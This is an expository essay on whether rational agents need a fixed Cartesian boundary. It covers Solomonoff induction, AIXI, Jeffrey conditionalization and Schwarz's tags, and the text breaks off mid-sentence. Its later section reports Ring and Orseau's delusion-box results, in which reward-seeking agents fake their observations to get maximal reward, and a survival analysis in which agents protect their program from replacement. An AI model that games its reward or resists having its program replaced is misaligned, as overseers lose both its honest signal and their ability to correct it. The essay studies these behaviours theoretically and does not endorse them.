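# Whether an agent needs a fixed Cartesian boundary between its senses and the world

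## The fixed channel between agent and world in Solomonoff induction and AIXI

In the theory of rational agents, a Cartesian boundary is a line between an agent and its environment that only designated observations and actions can cross. It is named after René Descartes, who argued in 1641 that the mind is distinct from the body and could exist without it. In the mathematics of learning machines, the boundary goes back to 1964, when Ray Solomonoff published a general method for predicting a sequence of symbols. Its best-known form dates from 2000, when the computer scientist Marcus Hutter extended that method to an agent that acts. Both theories put the learner outside the thing it learns about, connected to it only by the symbols the learner receives and, in Hutter's version, the actions it takes.

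Physical agents, by contrast, can be affected by the world through more than their senses. A robot is made of the same sort of matter as the room it stands in, and the room can heat, soak or crush it without sending anything through its camera. People who work on the foundations of the subject disagree about how much this matters. The boundary might be a harmless idealization, like the frictionless plane in mechanics, or an error that any theory of a real agent has to remove. To judge which, one needs to know exactly what assumptions the boundary involves and what it contributes to the theories.

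### The loop and the rule for changing beliefs

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) defines an agent as a system that interacts with an environment in cycles. In each cycle, the agent takes an action, which may depend on all its past actions and perceptions. The environment then produces a perception, which may depend on the same history and the new action. The agent's policy is the rule that maps histories to actions. Its beliefs are probabilities over hypotheses about how the environment works. The agent updates these probabilities after each perception and uses them to choose its next action.

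The usual rule for the revision is conditionalization. On receiving evidence $E$, the agent replaces the probability of each hypothesis $H$ by its probability given $E$:

$$P_{\text{new}}(H) = P(H\mid E) = \frac{P(E\mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}$$

Here $P(H)$ is the prior probability of the hypothesis, $P(E\mid H)$ is its likelihood (the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true), and $P(E)$ is the sum of likelihood times prior over all the hypotheses.

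Suppose a robot gives rain a probability of 30%, and its moisture light comes on during 90% of rainy hours and 20% of dry ones. Before the light comes on, the probability of rain with the light on is 0.27, and the probability of dry weather with the light on is 0.14. When it comes on, the probability of rain therefore rises to 0.27/0.41, or about 66%. The likelihoods account for the sensor's unreliability, so the robot is still unsure about the rain. But it is certain that the light came on, because conditionalizing on $E$ gives $E$ a probability of 1, and no later conditionalization can lower it.

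### Three assumptions in one boundary

Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) models the agent and its environment as two Turing machines, idealized computers that read and write symbols on tapes according to a fixed table of rules. Each machine has an input tape, an output tape and a working tape for its own calculations, and each machine's output tape is the other's input tape. The agent writes an action, the environment reads it and writes a perception, the agent reads that perception, and the cycle repeats. The working tapes are "mutually inaccessible", in Hutter's phrase, and hold each machine's "secrets". The two machines have symmetrical roles until Hutter adds rewards, which matter only to the agent.

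Three separate assumptions are packed into this picture:

- *Fixed format.* Before the first cycle the designer settles which symbols can appear on the agent's input tape, and that they appear one per turn.
- *Certain data.* The agent reads each symbol correctly, keeps it, and never again doubts that it arrived.
- *No other influence.* The environment can change the agent only by writing on the input tape.

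One of these three assumptions can hold while another fails. For example, a hospital monitor with a fixed set of readings can garble one of them, and a drone that rightly trusts its flawless readings can still hit a tree. An argument against the boundary may therefore refute one assumption without refuting the other two, and much confusion in this area comes from treating the boundary as a single thing to keep or reject.

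The fixed format looks like the most innocent assumption. Hutter points out that a large enough symbol set (he suggests all strings of length $2^{32}$) is sufficient for any purpose, since one can encode any smaller format in it. The agent may then have more to learn. For example, to play tic-tac-toe through a camera and a monitor, it must first learn to see and to draw. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) similarly allows any finite space of actions and perceptions. On this view, a new sensor is no threat to the theory either, because its readings appear as new patterns in the same stream of bits. That seems right, but it assumes that the world supplies a stream of bits in the first place. Soares (2015), in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, treats it as a separate problem to ensure that a physical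 environment has anything corresponding to "turns" and "observations".

### Solomonoff induction

Solomonoff's problem involves no actions. Each turn the environment emits one bit, and the predictor has to assign a probability to the next bit being a 1. The predictor has no information about the source except that some computation produces the bits.

The hypotheses are all the programs for a fixed universal Turing machine $U$ that print bits in order and never change a bit once it is printed. A universal machine can run any program supplied to it as a string of bits. A program that is $\ell$ bits long gets the prior weight $2^{-\ell}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. This is a numerical version of Occam's razor. Soares gives the intuition that there are $2^N$ possible explanations of $N$ bits, so any particular long one should get little weight. The programs are encoded so that none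 is the beginning of another, which keeps the weights from adding up to more than 1.

The predictor learns from each new bit by deleting every program that printed a different bit in that position or stopped before reaching it. The probability that the next bit is a 1 is then the total weight of the surviving programs that print a 1 next, divided by the total weight of all surviving programs that print another bit. This is conditionalization in its simplest form, since each program's likelihood for the bit is either 1 or 0.

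In a simplified example, the predictor has seen 010101 and only two programs fit the data. One is 10 bits long and repeats 01 forever; the other is 15 bits long and prints 010101 followed by only ones. Their weights are $2^{-10}$ and $2^{-15}$, a ratio of 32 to 1, so the predictor expects a 0 next with probability 32/33, about 97%. If the next bit is a 1, it permanently eliminates the shorter program, however well that program had predicted the earlier bits. It therefore matters a great deal that the data is certain, because a single misread bit would eliminate even the true program.

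Hutter writes the same thing as one formula. The universal prior probability of a string $x$ is

$$\xi(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where the sum runs over the programs $p$ whose output begins with $x$, the star standing for whatever comes after. Equivalently, $\xi(x)$ is the chance that $U$ prints something beginning with $x$ when fair coin flips fill its input tape. The predicted probability of the next symbol is the ratio $\xi(x_1\ldots x_n)/\xi(x_1\ldots x_{n-1})$. Because some programs stop printing, the probabilities of the possible next symbols can add up to slightly less than 1, a blemish that Hutter calls acceptable and correctable.

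Deletion can handle a random source even though programs are deterministic, because a program can store the random bits as data in its own text. Many programs then share one rule and differ only in the stored bits, and together they behave like a single probabilistic hypothesis.

The main theorem is from 1978. Let $\mu$ be the true probability distribution that generates the bits, and let $K(\mu)$ be the length of the shortest program that computes it. Solomonoff proved that

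$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbf{E}_\mu\Big[\big(\xi(0\mid x_{<t})-\mu(0\mid x_{<t})\big)^2\Big]\;\le\;\tfrac12\ln 2\cdot K(\mu)+c$$

where $x_{<t}$ is everything seen before turn $t$, $\mathbf{E}_\mu$ is the average over the histories that $\mu$ produces, and $c$ is a constant. On the left is the gap between the predictor's probability and the true one, squared and added up over all of time. The sum is finite, so the gap must shrink to zero (with probability 1). For a source that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the whole budget of squared error, from the first turn to eternity, is about 347 plus the constant.

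The theorem requires only that $\mu$ be computable. The predictor's hypotheses then include the true process, a condition called realizability. This assumes little about the source, but it requires the predictor to weigh every program. No computer can do this exactly, so Solomonoff induction is a standard for computable predictors but is not itself computable.

### AIXI

To cover cases where an agent's actions change its environment, as a chess player's moves change the board, Hutter started with an agent that already knows the true probabilities $\mu$ of the environment's responses. Standard decision theory gives the best policy for such an agent, as he acknowledges. His own contribution was to replace the unknown $\mu$ with a version of Solomonoff's prior in which the programs take the agent's actions as input. The resulting agent is AIXI.

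Each perception now has two parts, an observation $o$ and a reward $r$, which is a number. In cycle $k$ AIXI takes the action

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\big[r_k+\cdots+r_m\big]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Here $q$ is a program that might be the environment, $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits, and $U(q, a_1\ldots a_m)$ is what the universal machine prints when it runs $q$ on the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$, where $m$ is the last cycle the agent plans for. The innermost sum adds up the weights of all programs that would produce exactly those observations and rewards given those actions. Cycles $k$ to $m$ are imagined futures, but cycles 1 to $k-1$ have already happened. Their symbols are fixed, so any program that gets one of their observations or rewards wrong contributes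 nothing, just as Solomonoff induction deletes programs that contradict the data.

The square bracket holds the total reward in an imagined future. Each $\sum_{o_i r_i}$ averages over the perceptions that might come in cycle $i$, and each $\max_{a_i}$ represents the assumption that the agent will choose its best available action. The sums and maxima alternate because the agent sees the result of each action before choosing the next. The $\arg\max_{a_k}$ gives the immediate action with the highest expected total. AIXI takes that action, receives a real perception, and repeats the calculation for the next cycle.

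Hutter shows why the long horizon matters with an environment that is a series of chess games, with a reward of 1 for each win and nothing in between. An agent that maximized only its next reward would play terribly. AIXI plans to the end of the game and beyond, and it can work out the rules from its perceptions.

The formula assigns probabilities to perceptions but treats actions only as inputs to the programs $q$, so the agent has no beliefs about what produces its actions. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe the original AIXI as a Cartesian dualist because it assumes that its policy is fixed and that nothing in the environment overwrites it. They report the common comparison with a person playing a video game, who watches a screen and presses buttons but does not think the game is computing him. Two later variants,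 joint AIXI and reflective AIXI, extend the hypotheses to the agent's own actions. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likewise treats AIXI as a good theoretical model of an agent outside its environment, and contrasts it with an agent made of the same pieces as everything around it.

Hutter saw early on that robots would be awkward for this scheme. In the 2003 article he considers a robot that works perfectly until its battery is nearly flat and then stops for good. It has too little time to learn to recharge, so he concludes that such a robot needs some built-in ability to keep itself going, as animals have reflexes. He describes the stop as zero reward from then on, so the theory represents the robot's death as a particular sequence of inputs. Whether that representation is good enough is central to the anvil problem, the worry that AIXI would drop an anvil on its own head to see what happens.

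### Alice and Everett

AIXI considers too many hypotheses to inspect, but a toy example from the later debate has only four. The agent, Alice, writes one bit, and the environment, Everett, reads it and writes one bit back. Alice considers every fixed rule that could determine his bit from hers, and initially gives each a probability of 25%. She writes a 1, and Everett writes back a 1.

| Everett's rule | Answer to 0 | Answer to 1 | Before | Likelihood of the 1 | After |
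|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% | 0 | 0% |
| Always 1 | 1 | 1 | 25% | 1 | 50% |
| Copy | 0 | 1 | 25% | 1 | 50% |
| Reverse | 1 | 0 | 25% | 0 | 0% |

The probability of the evidence was $\tfrac14\cdot 0+\tfrac14\cdot 1+\tfrac14\cdot 1+\tfrac14\cdot 0=\tfrac12$, so the probability of each surviving rule rises from $\tfrac14$ to $\tfrac14/\tfrac12=\tfrac12$. If Alice wants to receive 1s, she should now write 1 forever. She does not know whether Everett copies her or always answers 1, but under both rules he answers 1 when she writes 1. To find out which rule he follows, she would have to write a 0, and she might get a 0 back.

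Alice keeps those four probabilities on her working tape. Suppose that between turns Everett rewrites them, putting 50% on "always 0" and 50% on "reverse", without sending any bit to her input tape. According to the new probabilities, writing a 1 is sure to bring a 0, while writing a 0 has a 50% chance of bringing a 1, so at her next turn she switches to writing 0. If Everett is in fact a copier, she now gets 0s. She reasons correctly from the probabilities on her tape, but she didn't arrive at them by conditionalizing on anything.

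Alice could not have predicted that Everett would change her working tape, because none of her hypotheses can express that event. Each hypothesis is a function from the bit she writes to the bit she reads, so it describes only which bit follows which. There are exactly four such functions, and she already has all of them. Giving her more hypotheses of the same type does not help. If Everett's answers can depend on the whole history and her hypotheses include every computable rule, Alice becomes something like AIXI, but each hypothesis is still a function from strings of her outputs to strings of her inputs. Some of these functions will match whatever bits she receives after the tampering, but none represents the tampering as a change in Alice.

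*The Problem with AIXI* argues that AIXI does not know its future behaviour depends on a changeable material object that stores its memories, and that it would not learn this by predicting the output of a sensor aimed at that object. In the example, the format never changed and Alice read every bit as Everett wrote it, so the faulty assumption is that the agent and the world have no influence on each other outside the channel.

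### What the channel provides

Researchers keep the channel because it makes the problem of learning well defined. When Soares surveyed the matter in 2015, nobody had stated the problem as exactly without it.

The fixed channel supplies the likelihoods that conditionalization requires, a number $P(E\mid H)$ for every hypothesis and every possible piece of evidence. In Solomonoff induction, the possible pieces of evidence form a list because their format is fixed, and a program that prints symbols from that list automatically has a likelihood for each of them. By contrast, a hypothesis that describes the positions and motions of all the particles in the universe could be true in every detail and still assign no probability to "the next bit is a 1" until someone specifies which particles make up the agent's input and which arrangement of them counts as a 1.

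The channel also makes it possible to score predictors. Soares states Solomonoff's problem as maximizing a logarithmic score. Each turn, the predictor's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the bit that came next. With logarithms to base 2, a prediction of 90% for the right bit scores −0.15, 50% scores −1, and 10% scores −3.3. Adding the scores over all turns, and then over all environments with weight $2^{-\ell}$, gives one number for each predictor. In 2007, Legg and Hutter built a similar measure for agents, using total reward instead of the logarithmic score. Both measures require a sequence of inputs that exists no matter what the agent does to its own hardware.

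With a score one can prove things. Besides the convergence theorem, Hutter gives a bound on losses. If each wrong decision costs at most 1, and $L_n^{\mu}$ is the expected loss over $n$ turns of a predictor that knows the truth, then the loss $L_n^{\xi}$ of the universal predictor satisfies

$$L_n^{\xi}-L_n^{\mu}\;\le\;2\ln 2\cdot K(\mu)+2\sqrt{L_n^{\mu}\,\ln 2\cdot K(\mu)}$$

If the informed predictor makes no mistakes and the source takes 1,000 bits to describe, the universal predictor never loses more than about 1,400 points in total.

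The results are weaker for agents that act. Hutter says that no active agent can have a bound of this kind. For example, the first choice between two doors might determine all later rewards, with the good door on the left in one environment and on the right in another. Any agent that picks a door does as badly as possible in one of them. Hutter does show that AIXI's predictions converge to the truth along the history that actually unfolds, and that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in one. He states AIXI's universal optimality in a stronger sense only as a claim he expects to hold.

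These results depend on all three assumptions. The likelihoods require the fixed format, and deleting programs requires data that are certain. The assumption of no other influence is less explicit. The theorems are about the numbers $\xi$, so they apply to an agent only while it computes those numbers. An agent in Alice's position no longer does so after the tampering, so the bound on $\xi$ doesn't indicate how well it will do.

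Dropping the assumption of a fixed channel brings back the problem of how to score a predictor, so it does not immediately produce a better theory. If the world can change the agent's internals and the boundary between them can move, it is unclear what a good predictor should be good at. Soares asks whether an agent should score higher for building itself a new sensor, or for altering its surroundings to make them easier to predict. Solomonoff's task does not specify how to score either action.

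## Whether the senses deliver certain evidence

In 1932 two members of the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists who wanted to base knowledge on logic and experience, disagreed about whether science rests on reports that nobody can doubt. Rudolf Carnap thought it did. He proposed that scientists test their theories against protocol sentences, simple records of what an observer experiences at a given moment, which need no justification. Otto Neurath replied that a protocol sentence is about a person, a place and a time, like other sentences of science, and can be wrong in the same ways. He compared science to a machine into which observers feed protocol sentences. When a new sentence contradicts what is already inside, a bell rings, and scientists must either replace the sentence or rebuild the machine. Carnap soon conceded that science has no absolute starting points.

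When an observation contradicts a hypothesis, Solomonoff's predictor always rejects the hypothesis, because it never withdraws a bit it has observed. Neurath's objection therefore applies to the assumption that the data are certain, but he offered no rule for how far an agent's beliefs should move when its evidence is itself in doubt.

### Cloth by candlelight

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave a rule for updating on uncertain evidence in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), in the chapter "Probability Kinematics". In his example, an agent sees a piece of cloth by candlelight. The glimpse makes green much more likely and nearly rules out violet, but the agent remains unsure about every colour. It is hard to state what the agent has learned for certain. "The cloth is green" is too strong. "The cloth looked green" is true of many different glimpses, some of which should have changed the agent's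 beliefs more than this one did. A sentence that described the exact quality of this glimpse would do, but Jeffrey saw no reason to think that the agent has such a sentence, or that one exists in English.

He therefore took the new probabilities of the colours as his starting point and asked what should happen to the agent's other beliefs. Suppose the agent also wants to know whether the cloth will be sold, which depends on its colour:

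| Colour | Before the look | After the look | Chance of sale, given the colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | .30 | .70 | .4 |
| Blue | .30 | .25 | .4 |
| Violet | .40 | .05 | .8 |

If the glimpse bears directly only on the colour, the chance of a sale given each colour stays the same. The agent can then combine its old conditional probabilities with its new probabilities for the colours. In general, where $E_1,\ldots,E_n$ are mutually exclusive possibilities that cover every case and $x_1,\ldots,x_n$ are their new probabilities,

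$$P_{\text{new}}(A)=\sum_i P_{\text{old}}(A\mid E_i)\,x_i$$

This is Jeffrey conditionalization. Before the agent looks at the cloth, the chance of a sale is $.4\times.30+.4\times.30+.8\times.40=.56$. Afterwards it is $.4\times.70+.4\times.25+.8\times.05=.42$. Without becoming certain of anything, the agent now thinks a sale is less likely, because the cloth is probably not violet, the colour that sells best.

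Ordinary conditionalization is the special case in which one of the $x_i$ is 1. According to Jeffrey's *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, it applies exactly when the agent now fully believes $E$ and its probabilities conditional on $E$ are the same as before. Jeffrey's own rule drops the first requirement and keeps the second, which *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning* calls rigidity. Radical probabilism is his name for the wider view that probabilities need not be based on certainties.

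Rigidity fails more easily than the candlelight example suggests. Suppose a cloth has a 50% chance of being green and, independently, the room has a 10% chance of having a green bulb rather than a white one. A green cloth looks green nine times in ten under either bulb. A cloth of another colour looks green nine times in ten under the green bulb and one time in ten under the white one. If the cloth looks green to the agent, the probability that it is green rises to 83% by Bayes's theorem. If the agent then learns that the bulb is green, the probability should fall back to 50%, since all cloths look green equally often in that light. But an agent that had applied Jeffrey's rule to just two possibilities, "green" and "not green", would stay at 83%, because its update left the cloth's colour and the bulb's colour independent.

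The philosopher Jonathan Weisberg used this pattern in 2009 to argue against Jeffrey. *The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning* replies that the agent in such a case has divided the possibilities too coarsely. In the example, looking at the cloth raises the probability that the bulb is green, given that the cloth is not green, from 10% to 50%, so rigidity fails and the rule does not apply. The rule does apply to possibilities that combine colour with lighting. That answers Weisberg, but it also means the usual examples are too simple, because a real glimpse nearly always gives evidence about the viewing conditions as well as the thing seen.

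Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, gives up rigidity instead. Someone who learns that $E$ is true may also change their mind about how it is true. A person who hears barking next door learns that there is an animal there, and also becomes surer that, if there is one, it is a dog. Yablo's rule, active conditioning, lets learning change both the probability of $E$ and the probabilities of the different ways $E$ could be true. A defender of the classical rule would say that this person learned something more specific than $E$, which brings back Jeffrey's question of exactly what they learned.

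### Where the new probabilities come from

Jeffrey's rule starts from the new probabilities of the colours and gives no reason why a glimpse by candlelight should give green a probability of .70 rather than .40 or .95. Carnap raised this objection, now called the input problem, in letters to Jeffrey in 1957. He had considered a similar rule but dropped it because he could not answer the objection.

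Wolfgang Schwarz (2018), in *Imaginary Foundations*, considers the gap serious. Given the inputs and rigidity, Jeffrey's formula follows from the ordinary laws of probability, so it adds almost no constraint on what an agent may believe after an experience. Yet experience does constrain belief, since a chemist who watches litmus paper turn red is not free to draw any conclusion she likes. Attaching fixed probabilities to each type of experience would not capture this constraint, because the same glimpse of a tablecloth should have a different effect on someone who knows the colours of the other tablecloths in the house.

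Hartry Field proposed in 1978 that an experience supplies a multiplier for the agent's odds rather than a final probability. Suppose a glimpse of a cloth in dim light raises the agent's probability that it is green from 0.3 to 0.6. The odds go from 3:7 to 3:2, so the multiplier is 3.5. A second look from the same place in the same light should change very little, but the same multiplier raises the probability to 0.84, and a third look raises it to 0.95. By glancing repeatedly, the agent could become almost certain of the cloth's colour without learning anything new. Daniel Garber made this objection in 1980, and it seems decisive against multipliers that depend only on the type of experience.

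Field's proposal does remove another difficulty, about the order of inputs. If one look sets the probability of green at .7 and another sets it at .4, an agent that follows Jeffrey's rule ends up with the probability set by the last look. Field's multipliers give the same result in either order. Marc Lange argued in 2000 that the order effect is harmless, because swapping the numbers is not the same as swapping the experiences. A glimpse that lowered the probability from .7 to .4 would have led to a different probability if it had come first. This is a good reply, but it assumes that the inputs depend on the agent's earlier beliefs and leaves open how. Weisberg also pointed to a theorem by Carl Wagner that seems to imply that Field's multipliers are the only systematic solution on which order makes no difference. It is therefore hard to satisfy critics of the order effect without running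 into Garber's objection.

Similar trouble arises in medical testing. *Pearl's and Jeffrey's Update as Modes of Learning in Probabilistic Programming* (2023) compares Jeffrey's approach with that of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and reports that they agree about a single test but may disagree wildly about several. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, and the test comes out positive for 90% of the sick and 20% of the healthy. One patient gets 200 positive results and 100 negative ones. Pearl's method multiplies the likelihoods of all 300 results and makes the disease virtually certain. Jeffrey's rule, with "positive" at two thirds and "negative" at one third, takes the weighted average of the probability of disease after a positive result (33%) and after a negative one (1.4%). This gives 23%, however many results arrive in the same proportion. If the tests err independently, Pearl's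 answer is right for this patient. Jeffrey's would suit a single smudged result judged two-thirds likely to be positive. The choice of method depends on whether the numbers count separate results or describe uncertainty about one result, which can't be determined from the numbers alone.

### Schwarz's tags

Schwarz approaches the input problem by imagining how to design a robot that searches for mushrooms. The robot has a database of probabilities about its surroundings and a camera that turns light into electrical signals. A small cube nearby and a larger one further off can produce the same signal, so the robot cannot tell from the signal alone which one is there.

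In the first design, each signal resets the probabilities of its possible causes to the frequencies with which those causes accompany it. This is Jeffrey's rule with the inputs read off a table, but it means that every signal erases what the robot knew before. If two causes accompany a signal equally often, the robot returns to even odds, even if it had good evidence for one of them a moment earlier. A better design stores the probability of each signal given each cause and combines it with the robot's current beliefs by Bayes's theorem. But the camera may be less reliable than the designer thought, so the robot should be able to revise these sensor probabilities too. To allow this, Schwarz puts the signals into the same probability function as everything else. The robot then follows the classical rule of conditionalizing on the signal it receives.

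This appears to require a mushroom-hunting robot to hold opinions about electrochemistry. Schwarz's main idea is that it need not. The database must contain one extra item for each possible signal, and the robot must become certain of that item when the signal arrives, but the item does not have to describe the signal. A bare tag such as "A" or "B" works just as well. Formally, each elementary possibility is a pair $\langle w,i\rangle$, where $w$ is a way the world might be and $i$ is a tag. By analogy with complex numbers, Schwarz calls propositions about $w$ real and propositions about $i$ imaginary. If $\rho(S)$ is the tag that goes with signal $S$, the robot's new probability for any proposition $A$ is

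$$P_{\text{new}}(A)=P_{\text{old}}(A\mid\rho(S))$$

The agent's beliefs about the world, taken by themselves, usually change by Jeffrey's rule, and the tags supply the inputs that Jeffrey left unexplained. Schwarz later called this "updating without evidence". For example, a robot with an imperfect thermometer shifts its probabilities over the possible temperatures without becoming certain of any of them.

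The tags also give the right result for a second look at the cloth. Suppose the robot gives red, green and blue a probability of 1/3 each, and expects a certain tag with probability 1/4 if the cloth is green and 1/8 if it is red or blue. When the tag arrives, the probability of green rises to 1/2 and the other two fall to 1/4 each. If the robot looks again from the same spot, it already expects the same tag whatever the colour is, so the tag's arrival barely changes these probabilities. A look from a new angle would bring a less predictable tag and change them more. Field's multipliers could not distinguish a repeated look from a new one because they did not record which experience the agent had just had.

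All this works only if the robot begins with sensible probabilities. The mathematics would also allow it to treat the tag for red litmus paper as strong evidence that the paper is blue. Schwarz acknowledges that a rational agent's starting beliefs must meet some further standard that his model does not supply.

### Whether the tags restore a fixed interface

Schwarz partly rebuilds the channel of certain data that Jeffrey wanted to do without, because his robot becomes certain of something each time a signal arrives. The robot gives a tag probability 1 and remains certain afterwards that it occurred when it did. But a tag has no content about the world that could turn out to be false, so Neurath could accept it and still hold that every report is open to revision. The robot can also doubt its camera, by including "a wire is loose" among its real hypotheses and expecting the tags to have little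 to do with colours if that is true. A Solomonoff predictor can do much the same, since its programs may contain a model of a faulty camera, so the two are closer on this point than one would expect from Jeffrey's rhetoric about certainty.

The robot needs a tag for every signal it can receive, so someone has to fix the list of signals in advance. Schwarz observes that an engineer could replace the photoreceptors with a different kind and adjust $\rho$, perhaps without touching the contents of the database. The physical interface can therefore change, but an engineer has to change it. If the robot attached a new camera by itself, it might receive signals for which it had no tags, and the model contains no rule for adding them. The robot can change only its interpretation of the tags. It does so by revising what Schwarz calls "bridge principles", the ordinary conditional probabilities that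 link tags to the world, as it learns.

His model still assumes that the world affects the agent only through its inputs. But the database and the circuit that carries out $\rho$ are physical objects, so heat from a motor could corrupt the stored probabilities without any signal arriving or any tag becoming certain. The certain item could instead be a physical record in the agent's memory, but that record would be exposed to the same heat.

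Schwarz's model bears on Descartes's own argument. To the robot, reality would seem to have an extra dimension that its senses revealed with certainty and that no physical fact could settle. It might conclude that physics is incomplete, even if it lived in an entirely physical world. Schwarz speculates that people may be in a similar position, and that the mind seems non-physical only because of the way brains process sensory signals. If so, an agent could have every reason to believe in a Cartesian boundary and still be wrong about it.

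### Radical probabilism in agent foundations

Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, presented Jeffrey's view to researchers on idealized agents in his 2020 essay "Radical Probabilism", where he calls the classical position dogmatic probabilism. In an imagined dialogue, Jeffrey asks a defender of that position to name one thing he is certain of after glimpsing the cloth, and the defender falls back on the experience of looking at whatever he was looking at. A classical Bayesian can give a better answer with Pearl's method, which adds an extra event with suitable likelihoods and conditionalizes on it. Schwarz does something similar with tags.

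Demski's stronger reason for siding with Jeffrey comes from logical induction, a method that Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016 for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. A reasoner that uses this method can change its mind because it has computed for longer, without any new observation to conditionalize on.

He also questions the best-known argument for conditionalization, that an agent planning to revise its beliefs in any other way will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose. For example, the robot's moisture light should raise its probability of rain to 66%, but the robot might plan to move to 50% instead. A bookmaker could then sell it two bets at prices it considers fair. The first costs 66 cents, pays a dollar if it rains, and is refunded if the light stays off. The second costs 6.6 cents and pays 16 cents if the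 light comes on, which has a probability of 41%. If the light does come on, the bookmaker buys back the first bet for 50 cents, which the robot now considers fair. The robot loses 16 cents on that bet, and the second bet's payout only makes up for this, so the robot is down 6.6 cents whether or not the light comes on.

To set this trap, the bookmaker must know the robot's plan in advance, and the light must be a definite event that both of them can recognize. Demski thinks this assumes too much. An agent that glimpses a cloth, or thinks about a theorem, may have no plan of the form "if $E$ happens, adopt this probability", and then the bookmaker has nothing to exploit. Demski keeps a weaker requirement, that an agent should not be able to predict which way its own opinion will move. If it expects its probability to average 50% tomorrow, that probability should already be 50% today.

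The weaker requirement does not separate learning from interference. When Everett rewrote the probabilities on Alice's tape, her beliefs changed without any proposition becoming certain, just as those of Jeffrey's agent do by candlelight. Jeffrey's rule applies equally well to Everett's numbers and to those from a glimpse. Demski responds that a radical probabilist trusts its future beliefs only when they come from a process it considers a good way of finding the truth, and tampering is not such a process. This distinction seems right, but it is not yet a rule, because someone still has to specify which processes qualify. With a fixed channel and certain data, a change of belief counted as learning if the agent had conditionalized on a symbol from its input tape, and any other change meant that something had gone wrong with the agent.

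## Agents the world can alter, and bridge hypotheses

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), the computer scientists Ring and Orseau asked what agents like AIXI would do if they could tamper with their own inputs, and if the world could alter their programs. They kept most of Hutter's mathematics but thought it unrealistic to place an agent outside its environment, and relaxed that assumption in stages.

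### The delusion box

A delusion box is any mechanism that lets an agent change its observations before they reach it. For example, a robot whose job is to keep a room tidy could hang a photograph of a tidy room in front of its camera. In the formal model, the environment consists of the box and an inner environment, and each action has a part for each. The inner environment receives an ordinary action and produces an observation $o^e_t$. The box receives a small program $d_t$ and runs it on that observation, so the agent sees

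$$o_t=d_t(o^e_t)$$

At first the box passes every observation on unchanged. Ring and Orseau considered four agents that differ mainly in what they value:

| Agent | What it maximizes | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward number in its observations | Sets the reward to 1 forever |
| Goal-seeking | Early success at a goal defined by its observations | Shows itself the observations that count as success |
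| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Feeds itself a sequence it can predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | The weight of possible environments it has ruled out | Does not use it consistently |

The agents do not know in advance that the box exists, so Ring and Orseau worked out how probable it must become before an agent uses it. Let $p$ be the reward-seeking agent's probability that there is a box, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward it expects if there is one and it leaves it alone. Programming the box to report the maximum reward of 1 is worth at least $p$. Leaving it alone is worth at most $p\bar r+(1-p)$, which generously assumes perfect rewards in any world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box no later than when

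$$p>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

If a reward-maximizing agent expects an average honest reward of 0.5, it will cheat by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. The goal-seeking agent can cheat at a much lower probability, because the value of success halves with every turn needed to reach it. If it could fake success in 3 turns and would need 10 turns to succeed honestly, a 1/128 probability that the box exists is enough for it to cheat.

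The knowledge-seeking agent is the exception because observations it generates itself can't help it tell one inner environment from another. Ring and Orseau argue this for a version that already knows the true environment, and expect the learning version to behave similarly. They present most of their results as arguments rather than theorems.

MIRI's interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013) compares the reward-seeking agent to rats that "wirehead", or stimulate their own reward circuitry when scientists give them the controls. Unlike a drugged animal, this agent is not impaired, because it changes only the reward and can still receive everything else the inner environment sends. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to overwrite their observations, so they can no longer see what the inner environment sends.

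None of this makes the agents bad at induction. The box is part of the environment, the observations keep their format, and the agent correctly records whatever arrives, so all three assumptions of the fixed channel still hold. The problem is that the agents' goals concern their inputs instead of the world that produces them. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2014) argues that an agent can avoid self-delusion if its utility function applies to its learned model of the environment instead of its observations. A robot that cares about the room would have no reason to hang up the photograph. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* adds that such an agent needs an accurate model, but points out that a bad model causes simpler disasters anyway. Someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer, for example, may shoot himself. Hibbard's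 proposal seems right, but it makes the agent's goals depend on what its model can contain, and AIXI's hypotheses leave out the agent's own workings.

Ring and Orseau's other change does break an assumption by letting the environment alter the agent directly. They put the agent's program inside the inner environment, though an infinitely fast computer outside still runs it. Each turn, the agent submits a new version of its program along with its action, and the environment returns the version that will actually run next.

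They defined a survival agent, which gets a utility of 1 whenever its original program is intact and 0 otherwise. They then considered a simplified world in which the environment can replace an agent's program only with that of a simpleton, which always takes the same action and sets the box to report a reward of 0. In that world, a reward-seeking agent with a box gets a reward of 1 for as long as its program is intact and 0 afterward, so its best policy is the same as the survival agent's. Its designers' rewards no longer influence it, because it can always give itself the maximum, and it only has to protect the program that does so.

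### An agent computed by its environment

A year later, Orseau and Ring (2012) removed the outside computer too, in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*. They first describe a space-embedded agent, whose program and memory are both part of the environment. Its current program $\pi_t$ proposes a successor, but the environment determines the actual successor. The agent needs no separate channel for actions and observations, because the environment can write any message directly into the agent's next state. In a companion paper on agents with alterable memories, Orseau and Ring show that in some environments only truly random behaviour is optimal.

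A space-time-embedded agent does not even compute its own proposals independently. The environment carries out all its computations, as the physical world carries out those of a brain. The value of a history of agent states up to time $t$ is

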